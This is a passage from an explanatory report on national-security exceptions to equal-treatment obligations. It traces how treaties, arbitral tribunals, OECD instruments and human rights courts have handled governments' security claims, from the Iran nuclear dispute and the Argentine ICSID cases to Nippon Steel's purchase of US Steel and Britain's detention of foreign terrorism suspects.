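The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has tested this promise. In a 2015 agreement, the United States and other powers accepted Iranian enrichment up to 3.67 per cent under inspection. After the United States withdrew, Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what civilian purposes normally require. Pandey cites a 2025 IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 it and Israel began a war that President Trump said was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported in May that Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025.

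Three weeks into the war, Iran submitted a paper to the review conference arguing that peaceful nuclear energy was "not merely a privilege" and that states must uphold the right to it without conditions. That goes further than Article IV, which makes the right conditional. But Iran's opponents had no agreed procedure for deciding that Iran had forfeited the right, and two of them had used force while talks were under way.

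The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*, the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said an important reason was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already imposes that duty on every party without nuclear weapons. Iran objected to being singled out and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites instead.

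Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) found general support for the principle of peaceful use, under safeguards, throughout the conference. The parties still disagree about what the principle includes, and in late November *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) listed peaceful uses among the areas where divisions remain. The 2010 final document, the last that a review conference agreed, encourages states to use multilaterally agreed guidelines for their export controls and calls for respect for each country's fuel-cycle policies. Suppliers quote the passage on export controls, while Iran relies on the same document for its right to enrich.

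## Investment and digital trade treaties that widened the exception

In 1986, a GATT panel concluded that it could not judge the American embargo on Nicaragua, but the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on the embargo that same year. Nicaragua had sued the United States there partly under a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which promised Nicaraguan ships access to American ports "on equal terms" with ships from the United States and any third country. The treaty's security exception covered measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests, without the GATT's words "it considers".

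The International Court of Justice (1986) compared the two clauses and concluded from the missing words that necessity was not for the United States alone to decide. It readily rejected the defence for the mining of Nicaragua's ports and the attacks on its oil installations. The embargo was harder to judge because it was an economic measure of the kind the treaty dealt with, and President Reagan had formally declared a threat to national security. But Nicaragua's policies had been the same for four years, and the United States had criticised them throughout. The Court had no evidence of how they had become a threat to essential security interests in May 1985. The United States might have supplied such evidence if it had not stopped taking part in the case.

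Iran later sued under a 1955 treaty with a nearly identical exception. In October 1987 and April 1988 the US Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States blamed Iran for the missile and the mine. It asked the judges for a "measure of discretion" over how it protected its security.

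The International Court of Justice (2003) did not decide whether the treaty allowed such discretion, because the United States had used force and the law of self-defence leaves a government no discretion over whether force was necessary. Iran accepted that the safety of American ships was a reasonable security interest, but the judges were not satisfied that attacking the platforms was necessary to protect it. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but never about military activity on the platforms. Its forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity" outside the original plan.

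Iran still lost because, as *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* explains, the U.S. attacks had not affected freedom of commerce between the two countries' territories, which the treaty protected. Iraqi attacks had already stopped production at the platforms hit in 1987, and the United States had banned Iranian oil by the time of the second U.S. attack.

The two cases showed that a government that wanted to judge necessity for itself had to write that into the treaty. The United States was slow to do so. Its investment treaty with Argentina, signed five years after the Nicaragua judgment, still used only the word "necessary", without reserving that judgment to the government.

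### Argentina's crisis under one clause

An investment treaty usually lets a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration and claim damages. At the end of 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed. The government ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and converted gas companies' dollar tariffs into pesos, which soon lost most of their value. American investors in those companies brought claims under the US–Argentina investment treaty. Argentina invoked Article XI of the treaty, which permits measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect essential security interests.

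Most of the investors complained of unfair treatment rather than discrimination. But Article XI limits every obligation in the treaty, including its national-treatment and most-favoured-nation commitments, so the tribunals were also deciding how far a government in a crisis could favour its own firms.

None of the tribunals accepted Argentina's argument that the clause was self-judging, meaning that Argentina could decide for itself whether the clause applied. In *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. Argentine Republic* (2005), a case at ICSID, the part of the World Bank that administers investment arbitrations, the tribunal reasoned that states wanting such a right write it expressly. The tribunals did accept that an economic crisis could threaten essential security. In a case brought by another gas investor, LG&E, the arbitrators thought that economic collapse could be as severe as "any military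 invasion".

The tribunals disagreed about the word "necessary" in Article XI. Customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, has an emergency defence called the plea of necessity. A government can rely on it only if its measure was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril" and the government did not help to cause the emergency. The tribunals in the cases brought by CMS and two other energy companies, Enron and Sempra, read these conditions into Article XI. Argentina lost all three cases because it could hardly meet the conditions, since its own policies had contributed to the crisis and economists can almost always suggest another policy.

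In 2006 the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina from liability for about 17 months of its economic crisis, starting in December 2001. In 2008 the tribunal hearing a claim by the insurer Continental Casualty borrowed a test from trade law. It asked whether Argentina had reasonable alternatives to its emergency measures, as a GATT panel had asked about Thailand's ban on cigarette imports, and rejected most of the claim.

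ICSID has no appeals court, but a committee can annul an award for a few serious defects, such as a "manifest excess of powers". The committee that reviewed the CMS award thought the tribunal had confused Article XI with the plea of necessity. A later ICSID award, *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), quotes the committee's decision, which explained that if Article XI applies, the treaty's main obligations do not, so there is no breach. Necessity only excuses a breach that has already happened. Henckels makes much the same distinction when she calls exceptions permissions.

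The CMS committee nevertheless refused to annul the award on this ground, and CMS kept its damages. As Mondaq explains, the committee thought the tribunal had applied Article XI badly but had at least applied it. The 2024 award mistakenly lists CMS among the awards annulled for this error. The committee in ICSID's *Sempra Energy International v. Argentina* did annul the whole award, in June 2010, for much the same mistake, which it called, in words Mahla quotes, "a fundamental error in identifying and applying" the law. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* put Sempra's loss at $128 million plus interest.

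Desierto finds no adequate method of interpretation in the CMS, LG&E, Sempra or Continental decisions, and proposes returning to the ordinary rules for reading treaties. The lack of a shared method seems to explain most of the disagreement between the tribunals. The treaty did not define "necessary", each tribunal chose its own body of law to fill the gap, and no higher court could choose between them. An Argentine official in 2001 could not have known which test the government would have to pass. A government drafting its next treaty might well prefer to judge necessity itself rather than face such unpredictable review.

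### One cancelled satellite contract, two treaties

Two cases against India allow a better comparison of wordings because both concern the same decision. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave Devas, an Indian company, the use of satellite radio spectrum. The government said it needed the spectrum for its armed forces and other public purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under India's treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom, which also owned part of the company, brought one under the treaty with Germany. The Mauritius treaty allowed measures "directed to" the protection of essential security interests, while the German treaty allowed them only "to the extent necessary" for that protection.

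In 2016 the Devas tribunal held, in a passage quoted in the 2024 ICSID award, that an investor challenging a security decision has a heavy burden of proof and must show, for example, that the government acted in bad faith. A majority accepted India's security defence for the 60 per cent of the spectrum that it attributed to military needs, and held India liable for taking the rest.

In 2017 the Deutsche Telekom tribunal also promised India some deference and did not require it to prove that cancellation was the only way to protect its security. But it rejected the defence entirely, partly because India wanted the spectrum for civilian as well as military uses. India therefore escaped part of its liability only under the treaty with the looser wording. Different arbitrators heard the two cases, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

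India began excluding review long before either ruling. Letters attached to its 2005 agreement with Singapore make a government's security decisions "non-justiciable", even when a tribunal is only deciding compensation. A 2009 declaration by India and Colombia does the same. India wrote both texts before it had lost a satellite case, so they show general caution about tribunals rather than a reaction to defeat.

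### The later wordings side by side

The United States chose a different formula in its 2004 model investment treaty, a template for negotiations whose exception covers measures that a party "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The tribunal in the 2024 case traced this wording to the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms judgments, after which the United States wanted to remove any doubt about who decides whether a measure is necessary.

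The resulting exception is broader than either of the older models because it lets each state judge for itself what is necessary, as the GATT does, and, like the friendship treaties, has no closed list of the situations it covers.

| Agreement | Operative words | Closed list of circumstances? |
|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1947 | "it considers necessary" | Yes |
| US-Nicaragua, 1956, and US-Argentina, 1991 | "necessary" | No |
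| US model investment treaty, 2004 | "it considers necessary" | No |
| US-Peru trade agreement, 2006 | "it considers necessary", and a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | No |
| US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, Article 32.2, in force since 2020 | "it considers necessary" | No |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, data provisions, 2020 | "it considers necessary", and such measures "shall not be disputed by other Parties" | No |
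| WTO electronic commerce agreement, 2024 draft | Applies the GATT exception and its counterpart for services | Yes |

The North American Free Trade Agreement confined its security exception to arms traffic, nuclear non-proliferation, and war or other emergencies. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced it, has no such list in its exception, Article 32.2. Canada therefore could not use the argument that prevailed against the steel tariffs at the WTO, that excess capacity is not an emergency in international relations. The United States could name the health of its steel industry as an essential security interest, and a panel could ask only whether it was sincere and whether the tariff plausibly served that interest.

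The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries including China and Japan, goes further for data. Its members promise not to make foreign firms keep their computers in the country as a condition of doing business there, and not to stop firms from transferring data abroad for their business. A member may depart from these promises for a legitimate public policy, and may judge for itself whether its measure is necessary, but it may not discriminate arbitrarily. If it cites security instead, the ban on arbitrary discrimination does not apply and the other members may not dispute the measure. Suppose a member requires cloud companies from country B to store data locally and exempts those from country C. B could call this arbitrary if the stated reason were consumer privacy, but would have no legal complaint if the reason were security.

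The agreement's general security exception keeps a list based on the GATT's and adds a heading for critical infrastructure. The same governments therefore accepted tighter limits on security measures for goods than for data. Perhaps they found it harder to predict which data would become sensitive.

WTO members have been more cautious with their own digital rules. A March 2024 draft of the WTO's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* applies the existing exceptions for goods and services "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). That keeps the closed list, though it is unclear how headings about uranium and arms shipments should apply to a data transfer. The United States declined to support the text that negotiators published in July 2024, and Ambassador Pagán named the security exception among the parts that needed more work.

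On 28 March 2026, 66 other WTO members adopted interim arrangements for the agreement while they continued working to bring it into WTO law, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026). The agreement will take effect 30 days after the 45th member accepts it, for those that have accepted it by then, according to Third World Network. The participants hope it will take effect by mid-2027 (MLex, *WTO members target mid-2027 entry into force of e-commerce agreement*, 2026).

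### Colombia's seized building site

A tribunal had to interpret the strongest American wording after Colombia seized the site of the Meritage, a luxury hotel and apartment complex near Medellín. Angel Seda, an American developer, was building it with his partners. Prosecutors took the land in 2016 because a convicted drug trafficker had once owned it and they suspected that later sales were used to launder money. The investors said they had checked the land's history and bought in good faith. They sought more than $255 million under the US-Colombia trade agreement, claiming, among other things, that Colombia had broken its promise of national treatment.

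Colombia first mentioned essential security in February 2022, three years after the case began and less than three months before the first hearing. It had previously described the fight against organised crime as a matter of public welfare. The agreement has the same footnote as the one with Peru, so Colombia argued that the tribunal had to dismiss the case without examining the security claim.

The United States agreed with Colombia. It told the tribunal that only the two governments could ensure good faith, and that an investor who suspected abuse could ask its own government to take up the matter. Seda and his partners were unlikely to get help this way, because their own government was supporting Colombia in the case.

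The investors also argued that the exception let Colombia keep the land but did not excuse it from paying for it, which resembles the American idea of "rebalancing" at the WTO. The ICSID tribunal disagreed, reasoning that when the exception applies there is no breach, and therefore nothing to compensate.

But the tribunal also rejected the claim that it could not review Colombia's use of the exception. It accepted that the words "it considers" made the clause self-judging. However, it reasoned that the footnote still required a tribunal to "find" something, and that Colombia's 2009 declaration with India showed that Colombia knew how to exclude review in plain words. The tribunal also relied on the International Court of Justice's 2008 ruling in a case between Djibouti and France that even very wide discretion under a treaty is subject to good faith. It then applied the plausibility test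 from the Russian transit case.

This reading of the footnote is hard to accept. "Shall find that the exception applies" permits only one finding, yet the tribunal applied the same test it would have used without the footnote. The negotiating record also supports Colombia. An American delegate said during the talks that use of the exception "is not subject to court review", although the tribunal treated this as evidence of only one side's intention. The tribunal's stronger argument was that an unreviewable exception would leave investors with rights that a government could cancel at will. That is a good reason not to agree to such a clause, but a weaker reason to disregard one already in a treaty between two governments.

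The review did not help the investors. The tribunal asked only whether the seizure could, on its face, serve the fight against drug trafficking. It found the connection plausible based on the land's former owner and at least ten property transactions between 2004 and 2007. The investors objected that Colombia had taken their property while leaving the suspected criminals' own proceeds alone. That comparison would have been central in an ordinary discrimination case, but the tribunal considered it irrelevant that another measure, taken or not, might have been more closely connected to the stated interest.

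The investors also tried to avoid the exception by using the agreement's most-favoured-nation promise to claim the better terms of Colombia's investment treaty with Switzerland, which has no similar security clause. The tribunal refused because the promise does not cover dispute settlement, and the investors wanted the Swiss terms so that their arbitration could continue. It dismissed the case without deciding whether Colombia had treated them unfairly, and left them to continue their challenge in the Colombian courts.

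### Whether wider wording led to more use

There is too little evidence to say that governments invoke the wider clauses more often. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* describes the 2024 award as the first publicly known one on a security exception containing the words "it considers necessary". The award came 20 years after the American model. The post also notes that relatively few investment treaties contain any security exception.

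Narrower clauses have produced more rulings. A government under enough pressure will apparently invoke whatever exception it has. Argentina's crisis led many investors to sue, and in at least five cases Argentina relied on a clause that tribunals could fully review. When the United States taxed Canadian and Mexican steel in 2018, it was still bound by the closed lists in the GATT and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

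Colombia's case suggests how broad wording might encourage governments to invoke a security exception. The tribunal held that the agreement set no deadline for doing so, which means a government can wait until a case is well advanced and then describe an ordinary policy as a security measure. It risks little beyond legal fees and may defeat the whole claim. The Argentine clause offered a similar reward, but Argentina had to defend its measures as necessary to get it. The tribunal in Colombia's case did accept, however, that Colombia had raised the exception late because complex criminal investigations had turned up new facts.

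Much of the relevant conduct would leave no public record. None of the new clauses in the table requires a government to announce that it is relying on security. An investor whose lawyers have read the 2024 award may decide not to sue, and members of the Asia-Pacific agreement cannot bring a dispute over security measures on data. A government can also block a foreign purchase through investment screening before a treaty protects the buyer. A tribunal that does rule may withhold part of the evidence, as the tribunal in Colombia's case did with passages on the criminal investigations. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to compare how one government treated investors under its older and newer treaties, including those who settled or gave up before arbitration. Governments rarely publish records of such cases.

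## The OECD's voluntary commitment to treat foreign investors equally

In 1976, most of the world's rich countries committed to treating foreign investors equally through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 members. No tribunal can enforce this commitment, whereas investment treaties let a foreign firm take a government to arbitration. The countries rely on one another to monitor compliance. Governments later made the OECD AI Principles non-binding as well.

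More than 50 countries have joined the OECD's *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (1976). Its central commitment is national treatment for companies owned or controlled by nationals of another participating country. A French-owned factory in Canada should face the same laws and administrative practices as a Canadian-owned one "in like situations". This treatment must be consistent with governments' needs to maintain public order and "to protect their national security interests".

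The security reservation is part of the commitment, so a government that favours domestic firms for a real security reason does not breach it. The wording does not specify which circumstances qualify or who judges a government's needs. An older text, in a collection published by the OECD (2012), referred to "essential security interests". Governments dropped "essential" when they adopted the OECD's *Revised Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (2023), and this change seems to widen the reservation. In the same revision, they agreed that exceptions to national treatment should be "limited and proportional".

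The Declaration's larger gap is that it does not deal with a government's right to regulate the entry of foreign investment. Canada could stop the French company from buying the factory without departing from national treatment. This scope exclusion matters because governments usually screen foreign investors for security risks when they apply to buy a company.

The OECD has separate, binding rules on the entry of foreign investment. Its *Codes of Liberalisation User's Guide* (2023) explains that members must gradually remove restrictions and treat investors from all member countries alike. But a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and here too there is no closed list. Screening counts as a restriction only if it affects "the effective carrying out of the operation", so a government can screen thousands of purchases, approve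 nearly all of them, and argue that it has restricted only the few it stopped.

### What governments have to report

Although national treatment is a voluntary commitment, the OECD's *Third Revised Decision of the Council concerning National Treatment* (1991) requires governments to notify the organisation of any exception within 60 days of adopting it. An OECD committee examines each country's exceptions at least every three years, unless the organisation's governing Council decides otherwise. A government that wants to keep an exception has to give its reasons, and the committee suggests ways to withdraw it.

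Suppose a country reserves coastal shipping for domestically owned companies. It would have to list this as an exception and defend it at each examination, where other governments might suggest opening some routes. A government whose companies lost business could also refer the matter to the OECD. The committee could report its conclusions to the Council, but the Decision gives it no power to award compensation or authorise retaliation.

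In 1988, all participating governments pledged not to introduce new exceptions. According to the OECD, the remaining exceptions are mostly in a few sectors, such as mining, transport, fisheries and broadcasting, and governments have narrowed or dropped some exceptions, either on their own initiative or after an examination.

Governments report security measures on a separate list, solely for transparency. The committee may examine these measures, but under the Decision its proposals for withdrawal are aimed at exceptions, and security measures do not count as exceptions. If the country with the shipping rule said it needed a domestic fleet in wartime, it would face less pressure to open the market.

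The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Member Country Measures concerning National Treatment* (1986) urged member governments to describe their security measures in as much detail as possible and to confine them to areas where security concerns "are predominant". Under the binding rules on entry, the OECD similarly encourages members to register security restrictions as ordinary reservations, which other members then review periodically. Governments are not legally required to accept this scrutiny in either case.

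### The 2009 guidelines

In May 2009 the OECD Council adopted guidelines on how governments should restrict investment for security reasons. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines for Recipient Country Investment Policies* (2009) sets out four principles:

- **Non-discrimination:** governments should generally treat "similarly situated investors in a similar fashion". If general rules are not enough, action against one investment should be based on the specific risk it poses.
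- **Transparency and predictability:** governments should publish their criteria, consult before changing them and set strict time limits for reviews.
- **Proportionality:** restrictions should be no greater than security requires, and governments should use them only as a last resort. An agreement that reduces the risk is better than a prohibition.
- **Accountability:** ministers or heads of state should take any decision to block an investment, and governments should consider oversight by parliament and the courts.

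The proportionality principle requires more of a government than the WTO panels did, since they never considered whether a milder measure would have worked. But the guidelines also state that essential security concerns "are self-judging". A government should use rigorous risk assessment to decide what it needs, but nobody can overrule its decision.

The principle of non-discrimination also leaves governments considerable freedom. A company that takes orders from a hostile intelligence service is not "similarly situated" to one that does not, so treating the two differently may be sensible. But a government that wants to protect a domestic firm could draw the same distinction on much weaker evidence.

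Governments discuss one another's policies at regular OECD meetings. The OECD's *Investment policy developments in 62 economies* (2026) lists the measures that participants adopted between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How screening spread

Investment screening is a case-by-case review that ends in approval, conditional approval, or prohibition. The number of economies with a screening system rose from 21 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. There were 37 in 2022, and Dawn (2023) reported that those 37 already held 68 per cent of the world's stock of foreign direct investment.

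Governments also began to screen more kinds of business. UNCTAD's *Governments still want foreign investment, but on more selective terms* (2026) finds that screening has spread particularly in critical technologies, sensitive data and infrastructure. Investors notified Italy's government of 4 transactions involving critical and emerging technologies in 2014 and 122 in 2022, according to the OECD's *Managing security implications of international investment*. The Italian category includes pharmaceuticals, robotics and cloud computing as well as defence technology. Spain recorded one notification about a supplier of critical inputs in 2020 and more than 50 in 2023.

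Crises prompted some of this growth. France, Germany, Japan, Poland and Spain permanently changed their screening systems in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Canada and the European Commission called for closer attention to investors with Russian ties.

A growing share of investment therefore goes through review. The *OECD Report* by the law firm Linklaters puts the share in Finland at 3.7 per cent in 2017 and 9.2 per cent in 2019. In France, it rose from 11 per cent in 2017 to 23 per cent in 2020.

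UNCTAD found that governments blocked fewer than 1 per cent of the projects they screened. In 2022 Germany and the United Kingdom each approved 98 per cent of screened deals without conditions, while Italy approved 92 per cent and Spain 86 per cent. France attached conditions to 44 per cent in 2023. The OECD warns against comparing these figures directly, because countries design their systems differently. The British system, for example, covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, so a government can screen for security and still formally give foreign investors national treatment.

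### Screening in the European Union

European Union governments have made screening both more orderly and more widespread. Each member state decides whether to approve an investment, and member states exchange information through a common framework. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report on the screening of foreign direct* (2025), 24 of the 27 member states had a working screening system by the end of 2024, and national authorities handled 3,136 cases. They approved 86 per cent of formally screened investments without conditions and 9 per cent with conditions, and prohibited 1 per cent. The remainder probably includes deals that investors withdrew.

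Screening systems have since taken effect in Ireland, Greece, Bulgaria and Croatia, and *Navigating in the dark*, an article on Mondaq by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that every member state now has one. In late 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised regulation. The article explains that it will require all member states to screen a minimum set of sectors and will align some of their procedures. It will also let them screen indirect investments, such as an American company's purchase of a German chip designer through a subsidiary in Ireland.

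Aligned procedures should make screening more predictable, as the 2009 guidelines recommend. But the minimum list requires governments to screen sectors they might have preferred to leave open.

For companies based in the EU, EU law provides a stronger check on governments' security claims than the OECD guidelines, which leave the final judgment to each government. Hungary blocked a Hungarian company with foreign owners from buying a quarrying business, saying it needed to secure supplies of gravel, sand and clay. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary because the purchase did not pose a serious enough threat to a fundamental interest of society.

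### Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. The American steelworkers' union opposed the sale, as did both main parties' candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which government departments review foreign purchases, could not agree on whether the security risks were manageable. It left the decision to President Biden, who blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025. He argued that the country needed a strong, domestically owned steel industry.

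This is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's argument for steel tariffs, that the United States was losing capacity it would need in an emergency. Nippon Steel was promising to invest in American mills, which would still be on American soil in a war. Officials reasonably worried that a foreign owner might later cut American production to protect its plants elsewhere. But Nippon Steel had offered the government a veto over reductions in capacity, the kind of agreement the 2009 guidelines recommend over a prohibition. Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival that had also bid for US Steel, would not have needed the committee's approval.

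Biden's decision met one of the guidelines' tests for accountability because the head of state made it. The courts were a weaker check, since American law lets a buyer challenge the fairness of the procedure but not the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens security. The two companies sued, arguing that Biden had prejudged the review for political reasons. President Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and allowed the purchase in June, before any court had ruled on that claim.

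Under conditions set by the Trump administration, Nippon Steel agreed to invest about $11 billion by 2028, keep US Steel's headquarters in Pittsburgh and appoint an American chief executive and a mostly American board. The government also received a "golden share", a single share that lets the president veto certain plant closures, the transfer of jobs abroad or a change of the company's name. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

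A veto over the company's plant closures has some connection with wartime supply, unlike a veto over its name. Biden's order was outside the OECD's promise of national treatment because it concerned entry, rather than the treatment of a foreign-owned company already operating in the United States. The golden share is unequal treatment of the kind the Declaration addresses, because it restricts such a company in ways that its American-owned competitors are not restricted. But the United States can rely on the security reservation, and there is no OECD tribunal where Japan could complain.

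The OECD committee has previously considered golden shares in privatised companies. In most cases it did not treat them as restrictions under the rules on entry, as long as governments applied them without discrimination. It would be hard to argue that the golden share in US Steel meets that condition, because the government demanded it in return for allowing foreign ownership.

### Did peer review restrain governments?

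Peer review may have influenced how governments screen foreign investment more than how much they screen. The number of screening systems has more than doubled since 2016, although the guidelines describe restrictions as a last resort. Many governments now publish criteria and annual figures, and the EU is aligning its procedures.

It is harder to show that the OECD caused the improvement in procedure, because governments also want to attract investors, who value clear rules and deadlines. An inventory of adopted measures leaves out proposals that a government abandoned after its peers objected. The guidelines may even have encouraged screening by giving governments a respectable model to copy.

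Peer review has probably worked better on restrictions written into law. The OECD reports that members' reservations to its rules on entry have declined over the years. Its *Global FDI restrictions rise for the first time since 2018* (2025) describes the latest rise in its index of statutory restrictions as small and the first in six years. But the index does not count security screening. A country that replaced a ban on foreign ownership of ports with a power to refuse individual buyers would look more open on the index, even if it refused most of them.

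This difference makes sense because other governments can read a law that excludes foreign companies and ask for its repeal, whereas a refusal to approve a single purchase often depends on confidential intelligence. By the time the OECD discusses a refusal, the buyer has usually gone elsewhere. The rules are also ageing, and companies have noticed. In June 2026, Business at OECD's *Business calls for future-proof investment frameworks in an era of economic security* (2026) recorded a request from the OECD's business advisers for a review of the 2009 guidelines, with practical advice on keeping measures targeted.

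### Do most investors still enter on equal terms?

The best evidence for the more optimistic view is that governments rarely block investments. They also continue to seek foreign capital. Of the 229 investment measures that UNCTAD recorded in 2025, 73 per cent favoured investors, although the share of restrictive measures had grown from 19 per cent in 2016 to 27 per cent.

However, a low prohibition rate can be misleading. Suppose a government screens 100 risky deals and blocks 5 of them. If it then extends screening to another 900 harmless deals, the share it blocks falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even though the government is as strict as before and now delays ten times as many buyers. The rate also omits investors who withdrew or never applied. Dawn reported that the number of mergers and acquisitions withdrawn because of regulatory or political concerns rose by a third in 2022.

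Even foreign buyers that win approval may not get equal terms. Where screening applies only to foreigners, a foreign buyer has to disclose its plans and wait for a decision, while a domestic rival can buy at once. A seller may accept a lower offer from a domestic buyer to avoid the delay. In France, the government also imposed conditions on many of the foreign buyers it approved.

The totals also combine investors from friendly and rival countries. A government could approve every Canadian purchase and refuse every Chinese one, and still report a very low refusal rate if few Chinese companies applied. The figures therefore support the claim that governments let in most of the foreign investors they screen. Testing whether governments treat investors from different countries equally would require them to publish their decisions by the investor's nationality and the type of business, including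 deals that investors withdrew.

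## Human rights treaties and the Council of Europe's AI convention

When a government detains people for security reasons, it takes away their liberty, which is a more serious harm than the deal a foreign investor loses when turned away on the same grounds. Human rights treaties therefore require a government to meet much stricter conditions before it may treat some people worse than others in deciding whom to detain.

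Governments may restrict some rights in these treaties even in normal times. They may restrict peaceful assembly to protect national security, for example, if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government can go further and suspend, or derogate from, a right such as liberty, but only in an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The suspension must be strictly necessary, and the government must notify the other parties. Some rights, including freedom from torture, cannot be suspended even then.

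Article 4 also forbids emergency measures that discriminate "solely" on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The Covenant's general equality guarantee, Article 26, has a longer list that includes national origin and any "other status", both of which Article 4 omits. Interning everyone of one religion would therefore break Article 4 however grave the danger, but interning the citizens of an enemy state might not. The usual explanation is that the drafters had wartime in mind, when governments commonly detain enemy nationals.

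Foreigners still have some protection despite the omission. A government must show that the situation strictly requires the measure, and the measure must be consistent with the government's other obligations under international law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British courts had to decide how much protection these conditions give.

### Foreign terrorism suspects in Britain

The British government concluded that al-Qaeda threatened the country, mainly, though not only, through foreign nationals living there. It could not deport some suspects because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids sending people to countries where they might be tortured. It often could not prosecute them either, because the evidence would not have stood up in a criminal trial. The Convention also allows a government to detain a foreigner for deportation only while it is pursuing the deportation.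 Parliament therefore passed a law in two weeks that gave the Home Secretary a new power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) reproduces the notice of derogation that Britain lodged in December 2001. The notice describes the threat, names the new law, and explains why existing powers were not enough, which is more than any government that invoked Article XXI of the GATT ever had to put on record. The power to detain would expire after 15 months unless Parliament renewed it, and it needed renewal every year after that. A tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, reviewed each case regularly and could release a detainee. The government detained 16 people under the law, and any of them could go free by leaving the country.

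Seven detainees challenged the derogation. In July 2002 the tribunal, which had seen secret evidence, accepted that there was an emergency. It accepted that the government might have had other ways of protecting the public, but did not think this made detention unnecessary. It ruled the derogation unlawful, however, because the law applied only to foreigners. Many British citizens also fitted the definition of a suspected international terrorist, and the Home Secretary thought some of them were at liberty in Britain.

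The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling three months later. It reasoned that a foreign suspect had no right to live in Britain, only a right not to be removed for the time being, so his position was not comparable to a citizen's. The two courts disagreed about whether the law's purpose was to control immigration, where foreigners are in a different position from citizens, or to prevent bombings, where a British suspect is as dangerous as a foreign one.

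In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted by eight to one that there was an emergency, though two of the eight did so with "considerable hesitation". Lord Hoffmann, the dissenter on this point, thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation. But the majority agreed with the tribunal about equality. The government was dealing with British suspects without detaining them, so it was hard to see why the situation strictly required it to detain foreign ones. The foreign suspects' freedom to leave Britain also weakened the government's case, since a dangerous man could go on plotting from France. The Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the European Convention. Lord Bingham said the scheme also broke Article 26 of the Covenant.

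Judges are badly placed to assess how dangerous al-Qaeda is, and these judges made little attempt to do so. They compared how the government treated two groups that it considered dangerous for the same reason, and used its treatment of one group as evidence of what it needed to do to the other. WTO panels have taken almost the opposite approach, deciding for themselves whether there is an emergency but then asking only whether the measure plausibly relates to it. The British scheme would probably have passed that test, because there was a real emergency, the government had named its security interest, and detaining suspects is obviously connected to preventing attacks.

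### What Britain did next

The ruling did not itself free any detainees, because a declaration of incompatibility leaves a British law in force until Parliament changes it. Most of the detainees stayed locked up until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could include curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors. The orders applied to both citizens and foreigners. Britain also withdrew its derogation.

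The government had therefore responded to a ruling on discrimination partly by extending restrictions to its own citizens. A rule of equal treatment allows this because it sets no minimum standard of treatment. Still, control orders were milder than prison, and the need to include citizens seems to have made Parliament more careful. The House of Commons debated the 2001 law on the floor for three days, whereas a dispute between the two Houses over control orders kept Parliament sitting through the night. Timing may partly explain the difference, because the first vote came weeks after the attacks and the second more than three years later.

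Nationality still mattered. In August 2005 the government used ordinary immigration powers to detain several of the same men again. It now hoped to deport them to countries that would promise not to mistreat them.

Eleven of the detainees had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where the British government argued that its own highest court had been wrong. In February 2009 the Strasbourg judges sided with the Lords. Their central finding was that the measures "discriminated unjustifiably between nationals and non-nationals", according to the summary in Inner Temple Library's *A and Others v United Kingdom (Application No 3455/05)* (2009). The judges again accepted that there had been an emergency, although no other European government had derogated from the Convention over al-Qaeda. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) notes that they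 also found that British law gave the men no right to compensation. They awarded each successful applicant a few thousand euros at most.

### Nationality and the race convention

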